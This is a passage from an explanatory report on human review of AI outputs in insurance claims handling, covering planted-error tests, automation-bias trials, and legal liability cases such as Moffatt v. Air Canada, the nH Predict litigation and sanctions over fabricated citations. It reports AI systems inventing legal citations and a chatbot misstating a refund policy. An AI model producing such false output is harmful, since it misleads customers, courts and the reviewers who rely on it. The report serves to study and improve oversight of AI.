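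If the invented firm plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, the measured catch rate is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. About 22 of the 40 real errors would get past review each month at the lower limit, and about ten at the upper limit. The interval includes 48%, so this test alone couldn't show whether reviewing everything is better than reviewing the selected 400. The firm would need to plant about 150 errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%.

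Fifty planted errors are too few to judge any one reviewer reliably. If one of the four reviewers received 12 and caught eight, the interval for that reviewer's catch rate would run from 35% to 90%. The firm should use the results to find weak points in the process, such as a kind of injury that everyone misses, and should not use the results in pay reviews.

Planting all 50 errors in one month would more than double the number in the queue, which might make reviewers more alert than usual. Planting ten a month for five months would come closer to normal conditions. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not which files it has altered. The firm should also explain each planted error promptly, because a handler who learns in December about a mistake from August will have forgotten the file.

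### Why a low rate of changes proves little

Many firms already record how often reviewers change the model's output, but a low figure is not necessarily good news. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers change 24 of 2,000 valuations in a month, and every change corrects a real error. There are at least three possible explanations for the low figure.

| Errors made by the model | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors missed |
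|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (1.2%) | 100% | 24 | 0 |
| 40 (2%) | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| 240 (12%) | 10% | 24 | 216 |

The rate of changes is the error rate multiplied by the catch rate, plus any needless changes, so the firm can't calculate either rate from it alone. The firm needs the control sample to estimate the error rate and planted errors to estimate the catch rate. In the bottom row, a control sample of 100 would contain about 12 errors, so the firm could identify that case quickly. Telling the top two rows apart would take many months of samples.

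Tracking how often reviewers change the AI's output is more useful for spotting differences over time or between reviewers. If the rate of changes halves while 2% of valuations in the control sample are still wrong, reviewers are probably catching half as many errors as before. If the firm assigns files at random and reviewers change 1.2% of them on average, chance is an unlikely explanation for a reviewer who changes none of their 500 files in a month, because it would produce that result only about once in 400 months. A manager should look at that reviewer's files before drawing conclusions, since the cause could be a faulty screen or an impossible workload.

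A high rate of changes is no proof of good review either, because handlers may be rewriting sound letters in their own style.

### Choosing between remedies

The table gives rough monthly costs for the invented firm, at the £90 an hour used earlier.

| Remedy | Extra monthly cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Handler values the claim before seeing the model's figure | 134 hours, £12,000, compared with 12-minute reviews | The handler may still switch to a wrong figure |
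| Opening the source of each key fact | 50 hours, £4,500 | Misses facts the model left out |
| Enough reviewers for 12 minutes a valuation, not six | 190 hours, £17,000 | Extra time does not guarantee attention |
| Second reviewer for 400 selected valuations | 80 hours, £7,200 | Each reviewer may rely on the other |
| 50 planted errors | 27 hours, £2,400 | Measures the problem without fixing it |
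| Tracking changes | A few hours of a manager's time | Ambiguous without the other measures |

There is a plausible case for having reviewers decide before they see the output, and earlier research supports it, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Newer evidence is less clear. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the model's scored 82%, those who saw the model's answer first scored 85%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of that size.

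That trial doesn't settle the matter for claims, because the model was usually right. When it is, encouraging people to defer to it raises the average score, even though it also encourages them to defer when the model is seriously wrong. The trial also found that when clinicians went first and gave the model their answers, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A firm that wants two separate opinions must therefore keep the handler's figure from the model, as well as the model's figure from the handler.

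Deciding first also doesn't prevent someone from changing their mind for a bad reason. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

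When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomly assign the sources, so physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously. Still, a reviewer needs to do more than confirm that a link leads to a relevant page. In the injured wrist case, the medical report does contain the words "a further four months", and a hurried handler could take them as support for the wrong figure.

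Source checks work best when they are much quicker than doing the task again. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance if people could easily verify the answer, and other research in which explanations increased it. Worledge and colleagues found their largest savings on requirements that involved searching many pages for a specific fact. If a document is missing, nobody can check the output against it, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The claims system should therefore block approval until the handler has the full medical report, not just a summary.

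A second reviewer is good value only if they look at the file afresh. About 13 errors remain after one review of the 400 selected valuations. An independent colleague with a 60% catch rate would find nearly eight of them, at about £940 each. If the colleague relied on the first reviewer's approval and caught only 20%, each error found would cost about £2,800, barely less than the £3,000 loss it prevents. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second helps keep the reviews independent at no extra cost.

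Warnings on individual outputs are another option. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, in which three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating that was based on the average from three other models and shown with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped.

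Such warnings would be less useful at the invented firm's error rate. If they flagged 80% of wrong valuations and 10% of correct ones, they would flag 32 wrong valuations and 196 correct ones each month. Six in seven warnings would be false, and people tend to stop using systems that raise too many false alarms.

If its budget is limited, the firm should first make sure that reviewers have the documents and enough time, then plant errors to find out whether that was enough. For judgements such as injury values and liability, it is worth the extra time to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. For a date or a policy number, checking the source is quicker and probably just as good.

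### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer may spot an error and still let it through because objecting is too much trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If a handler can approve a valuation with one click but must complete a form to reject it, the design encourages approval. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

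Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, says a lawyer who lacks the time, understanding or authority to challenge a system is like a fuse, there to absorb the failure when something goes wrong. To avoid putting handlers in that position, the firm should let them hold any output without a manager's permission, and should not count the time they spend investigating against their productivity targets. It should also record how often managers overrule them, because handlers will soon stop objecting if managers restore the model's figure nearly every time.

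The earlier rule that sends a claim to a senior handler when two valuations differ by more than 20% has a flaw of this kind. Disagreement delays the claim, so a handler who can guess the model's valuation might choose a figure close to it. The firm could remove this incentive by also sending the senior handler a few randomly chosen claims whose valuations closely match.

### How juniors learn work they no longer do

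In the mammogram experiment, experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but didn't remove it. Claims handlers traditionally gained experience by valuing hundreds of small claims, which is the work a firm is most likely to give to a model. Fewer people may also get a first job in claims. TechSpot reports that entry-level postings for American claims adjusters have fallen 50% since 2025, though this doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

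Reviewing good drafts may teach less than it appears to. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood the material well but learned the least. A junior who approves 25 valuations a day might learn what a valuation looks like but still be unable to produce one.

General training about AI seems insufficient, since the 22 physicians who received recommendations with planted errors scored lower than the other 22 despite 20 hours of such training. Training on a specific tool may change behaviour more. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with a general technology course, or the course alone. Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those who had it with the general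 course. They also relied on it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers are harder to verify. The experiment did not measure whether they caught more of the assistant's errors.

Finding a false output may teach caution better than hearing about one. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Those students may have been more careful to begin with, which would also explain why they had noticed the fabrications. A firm can plant errors to give every junior the same experience without waiting for a real mistake.

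The invented firm could have each junior value ten closed claims a month without the model, then compare the results with a senior handler's figures and reasons. At 20 minutes a claim plus an hour of feedback, this would cost about £390 a month for each junior. Juniors would start reviewing live valuations only once they could reliably value ordinary claims themselves, and would keep doing some unaided work to maintain the skill. The firm shouldn't use their practice valuations as the correct answers for the control sample, because a beginner's mistakes could then be counted as the model's errors.

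## Who answers when the output is wrong

Even well-trained reviewers will miss some errors. At a 60% catch rate, the invented firm would still send out about 16 wrong valuations a month. Anyone who loses money through such an error has to find a person or company that owed them a legal duty. Whether they can find one depends largely on which side lost the money.

### A wrong valuation and a wrong letter

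If the handler had approved the model's figure of £2,290 for the driver with the injured wrist, and the driver had accepted it, the driver would have lost £900. Suppose that on another claim, worth £3,190, the insurer decides to accept half the blame, but the model drafts a letter accepting all of it and a handler posts that letter on the portal. The admission binds the insurer, which now owes £3,190 instead of £1,595.

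If the firm failed to take reasonable care, the insurer can claim its extra £1,595 from the firm under their contract. The driver has no contract with the firm, and English courts rarely hold that one side of a dispute owes the other a duty of care. If a solicitor advised her to accept £2,290, she may have a negligence claim against that solicitor. If she had no solicitor, she has little recourse. She could try to undo the settlement if the offer letter misdescribed the medical report, but the insurer would reply that she had the report herself.

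The insurer paid £900 too little, so it has no loss to recover and no reason to pursue the firm. Someone with a contract and a lawyer will usually notice an unwanted admission, but an underpayment may never be noticed. Private claims are therefore a weak remedy for underpayment, the error that hurts claimants most. The FCA's action on underpaid car claims suggests that a regulator can do better, but somebody still has to find the pattern.

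### From the reviewer to the supplier

English courts have decided very few cases about liability for AI errors. The best guide is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group backed by the Ministry of Justice. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind the courts. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT expects contracts to settle most questions of who pays, and negligence law to settle most of the rest.

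| Link | Who can hold them to account | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Handler who reviewed the output | The firm; a regulator, if the handler is a solicitor | Employment contract; professional discipline |
| Supervisor | The firm; a regulator, if the supervisor is a solicitor | Employment contract; professional discipline for poor supervision |
| Claims firm | The insurer; occasionally the claimant | Contract; negligence |
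| Insurer | The claimant, the policyholder and the FCA | The admission or settlement; the policy; the duty to handle claims fairly |
| Software supplier | The firm | Contract; negligence in some cases |
| Developer of the underlying model | The software supplier | Contract; negligence only rarely |

The handler will rarely pay compensation. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable to outsiders for its employees' negligence at work, including careless use of AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that vicarious liability does not extend to the tool itself. If no person was careless with the output, the insurer has to show that the firm was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the model.

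Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failures that could amount to professional negligence, including inadequate checks on an AI system before adopting it, too little testing, poor understanding of its limits, and a lack of human oversight. Using AI without telling the client may also breach the firm's duty. The standard is what a reasonable body of the profession would do, so it will rise as good practice spreads. A professional who avoids AI can also fall short of it. In one of the UKJT's examples, a solicitor fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a very large set of documents.

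Reasonable care does not require a perfect result. A firm that tested its model, gave handlers the medical report and enough time, and still missed that the model had misread the recovery period would have a respectable defence, unlike a firm whose handlers approved valuations without opening the report.

Proving that the error caused the loss should usually be easy. In the letter, the insurer only has to show that it would have owed half as much without the wrong sentence, and it does not need to explain why the model wrote it. Causation is harder to prove if the parties dispute whether a supplier's update introduced the fault. The UKJT suggests that experts could then test different inputs and safeguards, but this will work only if someone can still run the old version.

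### How far responsibility reaches the software company

The UKJT is more willing to hold the maker of a specialised application liable than the developer of a general-purpose model. In the UKJT's example, which A&O Shearman describes, the developer of software that helps radiologists read scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer could seldom have foreseen the one that went wrong.

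A tool for valuing injuries is specialised in the same way as one for detecting tumours, but its errors cost the insurer money rather than injuring a patient. English courts are slower to impose a duty to prevent purely financial loss than physical injury. A duty is more likely if the supplier has taken on some responsibility towards the insurer, for example by advising it directly on the model's accuracy.

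If the firm compensates the insurer, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 may let it recover a share from the supplier, but only if the supplier was also liable to the insurer for the same damage. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on its own contract with the supplier.

The supplier can also argue that the firm was partly at fault. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) treats how far the user checked the output as a central theme in dividing blame. If the instructions warn that a person must check every valuation, and the handler spent 20 seconds on the one in dispute, the court may reduce what the supplier owes. The warning can protect the supplier even when the firm's workload makes it unrealistic to follow.

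Product liability law is of little help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without proof of fault, but only for defective physical products that cause death, injury or damage to private property. It generally does not cover software supplied as a service. The Law Commission is reviewing how product liability law treats software, but extending the Act to software would not by itself cover the driver's £900, because that loss is purely financial.

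### What an insurer can delegate

An insurer can delegate claims handling to another firm, usually up to an agreed sum, but it remains responsible to regulators for ensuring that claims are handled promptly and fairly. Its contract with the firm should therefore state which decisions a model may help with, which ones a person must make, and whether the firm needs consent before changing tools. Otherwise the insurer may discover only after an error that the firm's supposedly experienced handlers were approving figures produced by a model. The contract should also state who pays to reopen underpaid claims, since neither company would profit from doing so.

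In the United States, an insurer can owe much more than the value of the original error. The law generally implies a duty of good faith into an insurance policy, and an insurer that breaches it may owe additional damages. Suppose a driver has $100,000 of liability cover, and the person he injured offers to settle for that sum. The insurer refuses because the model's estimate of the claim is $60,000. A jury then awards $400,000. The driver is personally liable for the other $300,000 and may sue the insurer for unreasonably refusing to settle.

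The insurer owes this duty mainly to the policyholder, so an injured person usually cannot use it just because the first offer she received was too low. But the duty is a good reason to have a person examine any serious claim in which the other side has offered to settle within the policy limit.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for automated statements is a small consumer case from Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares while booking a flight after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot indicated that a passenger could claim the reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada refused the refund.

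Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted by Low, 2024, in *Re*). The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so Air Canada was responsible for the information the chatbot gave customers.

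The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, according to Thompson (2024) in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Thompson reports damages of $650.88. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

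The decision is well known, but it does not bind English or American courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The tribunal also did not establish what kind of software the chatbot used, so the case is not direct authority on language models.

The central point would probably hold in England, though. The UKJT expects courts to attribute a chatbot's statement to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear label and a warning about accuracy might weaken that conclusion for a general information service. They would do little for a claims letter sent on an insurer's behalf, which is useless unless the recipient can treat it as the insurer's position. Whether a handler read the letter affects how careless the firm was, but the insurer has made the statement either way.

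### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The litigation over nH Predict concerns a promise about who would decide claims. nH Predict is a predictive tool, not a language model. naviHealth, a claims contractor, used it when reviewing nursing facility stays for patients recovering from hospital treatment. naviHealth began this work for the insurer UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

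Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse cover. The patients' insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. He limited the contract claims to breaches of the insurance documents themselves.

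UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegation. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers call nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps people plan for a patient's future needs. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of roughly 122 doctors, who individually reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. A spokesperson for the group's Optum business told Becker's that the tool does not make coverage decisions and that the lawsuit "has no merit" (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

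On paper, this arrangement is sound because it sends every possible refusal to a qualified person, as Florida's failed bill would have done. The dispute is over whether the doctors really decided, which a workflow diagram can't show. The court noted a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because the insurer started using the contractor and the tool at the same time.

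No court has decided whether the allegations are true. On 1 September 2026, a magistrate judge allowed the companies to amend their defence and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The amendment followed a dispute over damages. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that customers overpaid for plans that did not deliver what they promised. Under the court's earlier order, dated 21 May, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action are due to run into 2027 and the case is expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, though these dates may change.

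The surviving claims are already a practical warning to other insurers. An insurer that tells customers a professional will decide their claims has made a promise that its contractor can break. If the invented firm's insurers use similar wording, they should compare it with the time handlers actually spend on claims.

### Why one law firm escaped and others paid

Courts that punish false citations have divided responsibility between lawyers and their firms in different ways. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the case of the partner who added ChatGPT's citations to two motions, the judge sanctioned three lawyers but not their firm, Butler Snow. The *Sanctions Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025) gives reasons for not sanctioning the firm that concern both its conduct and the legal test.

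Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the error, the firm apologised, expanded its own review and paid another firm to repeat it. Twenty-eight outside lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more fabrications. Butler Snow was not sanctioned. At ten minutes each, checking 2,400 citations would take 400 hours, while checking the original five would have taken less than an hour.

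The legal test was at least as important. Under Rule 11, a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. But both of these were discovery motions, which Rule 11 does not cover. The judge had to use the court's inherent power, which requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she found no evidence of either in the firm's own conduct. If the same citations had appeared in a motion covered by Rule 11, Butler Snow would have had to explain why it should not share the blame.

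In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge applied Rule 11 and made two lawyers and their firm jointly liable for a $5,000 penalty. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms had to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. A lawyer at one firm had passed AI-generated research to the other, and nobody at either firm checked it before filing. The failure was as much in the handoff between the firms as in any individual's work. A strict AI policy doesn't guarantee that a firm will avoid sanctions. Goldberg Segalla had banned AI altogether but was still sanctioned after a partner cited an invented case on behalf of the Chicago Housing Authority.

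The judge held the head of the practice group responsible along with the partner and the drafter, because his name appeared on both motions. He had scanned one and approved it within about 15 minutes, and had not read the other. The judge reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and reported them to their licensing authorities. She also ordered them to send her decision to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She released two colleagues whose names were on the motions but who had played no part in them.

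Her view that the firm's controls were reasonable seems a little generous. The group head, a senior manager, had long run his team on the assumption that others had checked the citations, and the firm's policy did not require group heads to seek permission before using AI themselves.

Butler Snow also pointed out that real cases supported the same legal arguments, and the judge refused to treat this as a reason for leniency. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach* argues for proportionate sanctions that separate recklessness from honest mistakes, because false citations usually do little substantive harm. That is a fair argument about compensation, but the judge's approach makes more sense as a deterrent, because lawyers who already feel sure of the law are the most tempted to skip the check.

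### Supplier contracts and liability caps

Contracts for AI tools allocate risk through warranties (promises about the product), indemnities (promises to cover specified losses) and limits on liability, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains. Software suppliers commonly refuse to guarantee that output is accurate, exclude lost profits and cap their total liability at a year's fees.

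A cap like that may cover one bad letter but not a repeated error. Suppose the 8% bias in the earlier example ran the other way and the insurers overpaid smaller claims by £360,000 a month. They would lose £1.08 million before anyone noticed in the fourth month. If the firm pays its supplier £120,000 a year and the contract caps liability at that amount, the firm can recover at most a ninth of the loss from the supplier. The firm, any insurance it has bought and the insurers would have to cover the other £960,000 between them.

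A&O Shearman describes companies in this position as the "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but unable to pass the loss on to their own suppliers. English courts test many standard liability limits for reasonableness, but they may still uphold them against a business that had legal advice when it signed.

The firm probably can't persuade a large supplier to accept unlimited liability. It has a better chance of negotiating a higher cap for data breaches, an indemnity for losses after an unannounced update, and access to logs after an error. It could also limit its own liability to the insurers, though they have good reason to resist. Testing and review may be a cheaper way to reduce the risk than any clause it could realistically obtain.

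### Whether indemnity insurance covers AI errors

Professional indemnity insurance pays when a client claims compensation for negligent work. A traditional policy covers negligence whatever tool the professional used, so it may well cover an error in an AI-assisted letter even if it doesn't mention AI. But the insurer and the professional could dispute whether such a policy applies, and policy wordings are changing. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), written about clinical negligence, advises insurers to consider how their policies treat AI.

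Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection than claims companies. The SRA's minimum terms require their insurers to cover civil liability from legal practice and permit only listed exclusions, so an insurer can't add a general AI exclusion to the compulsory cover. Claims companies have no equivalent guarantee, so each has to check its own policy. In the United States, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for policies that include professional liability, which removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI. It is hard to tell how many 2026 policies contain such wording, so it isn't safe to say in general that AI errors are or aren't covered.

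These policies usually apply to claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If the model makes an error in 2026 and the insurer brings a claim over it in 2028, the 2028 policy applies, including any AI exclusion added since the error.

If the firm pays the first £10,000 of each claim, its policy contributes nothing towards an error as small as the £1,595 letter. For the £1.08 million overpayment, the firm pays the £10,000 once if the policy treats the thousands of overpaid claims as one event, but otherwise it may bear the entire loss. Before renewal, the firm should describe its AI use accurately to its broker and ask how the policy would treat one model error repeated across many files.

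### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how, when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

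Suppose a claims firm gives a handler six minutes to check a valuation, shows only the model's summary, and records the handler's name beside the approval. If the summary omits an injury, the handler had no fair chance of finding it. Recording the name makes the handler appear to be at fault and the firm look more careful, but it doesn't make the valuation any safer.

The reply is that without a named person, nobody checks. *Johnson v. Dunn* strongly supports this, because the drafter and the group head each left the checking to someone else. A rule naming one person to open each cited case would have removed that excuse. Elish's argument fits these lawyers poorly, because they controlled what went wrong. The drafter had access to a legal database, and the judge thought even a spot check would have exposed the false citations.

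The Butler Snow case fits her argument better, because the court sanctioned three people but not the firm, even though the firm's working habits had helped cause the error. But in *Lacey*, the firms paid. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal made Air Canada pay without blaming any employee, which shows that a company can be liable even when there is no named reviewer. The passenger had already received the wrong advice by then, so the company's liability did not remove the need to check the output.

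The nH Predict case may become the most useful test. UnitedHealth describes the doctors as the responsible decision-makers, which is right if they had the clinical records, enough time and real freedom to disagree with the prediction. If the company rewarded them for following it, their names on the refusals would prove very little about who made the decisions. The court has ordered disclosure of performance evaluations and pay records for relevant staff, which should help show which was the case.

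The firm should name a reviewer so that somebody checks the output, but hold that person responsible only for errors they had the documents, time, training and authority to catch. A manager should answer for the workload, and whoever approved the model should answer for its testing. At the invented firm, the handler would be responsible for ignoring the medical report if it was on the screen. Otherwise, the manager would be responsible for the oversight.

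### A record of what happened

The firm can apply that rule only if it knows what each person saw and did. The table lists the records the firm should keep for each reviewed output, with examples from the version of the wrist claim in which the handler caught the mistake.

| Item | Entry for the wrist claim | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The release and settings in use that day | Did the error follow an update? |
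| Instructions | The full prompt, with any past claims supplied as examples | Did the firm steer the model towards a low figure? |
| Sources | The claim form, accounts of the accident and medical report | Did the model have the complete report? |
| Output | £2,290, with four months for the wrist | What did the handler see? |
| Changes | Four months corrected to twelve; total raised to £3,190 | Did review alter the result? |
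| Reviewer | The handler's name and authority limit | Could this person change the figure? |
| Time | When the handler opened the report, submitted a valuation and approved the offer | Was there time to read the evidence? |
| Reason | "The four months run from the examination, eight months after the accident" | Why did the handler disagree? |

The firm needs to store the output because running the same model again may produce different words, and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version. Software can capture everything except the reason, which the handler can add in a sentence or two. For routine letters that nobody reads before they are sent, the firm should keep the same technical details and record the rule that allowed the letters to go out.

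These records can help the firm's opponents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the companies to hand over documents about nH Predict's design, goals and use, staff training, expected savings, government investigations, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. They must also identify the people who developed the tool and those who sat on the board. Some of the material dates from 2017, two years before the insurer began using the tool, because the patients want to compare the insurer's practices before and after.

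The order does not require the companies to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, or the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. Even so, InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the companies needed an extra month, citing the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. A firm that stores its records by claim, in searchable form, should be able to collect them with much less work.

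Missing records can hurt the firm. A&O Shearman reports the UKJT's view that a court may draw inferences, or treat a claimant's evidence more generously, when a defendant's failure to keep information has contributed to the uncertainty. A firm that deletes relevant records once it expects a dispute is in an even worse position. It should set a retention period in advance, based on data protection law and how long people have to sue, and suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

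An opponent may also ask for the firm's control samples and planted-error tests. Results showing that handlers miss 40% of material errors are damaging evidence if the firm did nothing about them, but they help to show that it took reasonable care if it responded by giving handlers more time or adding a second check. Managers should therefore record what they did about each poor result, who decided it, and when the change took effect.
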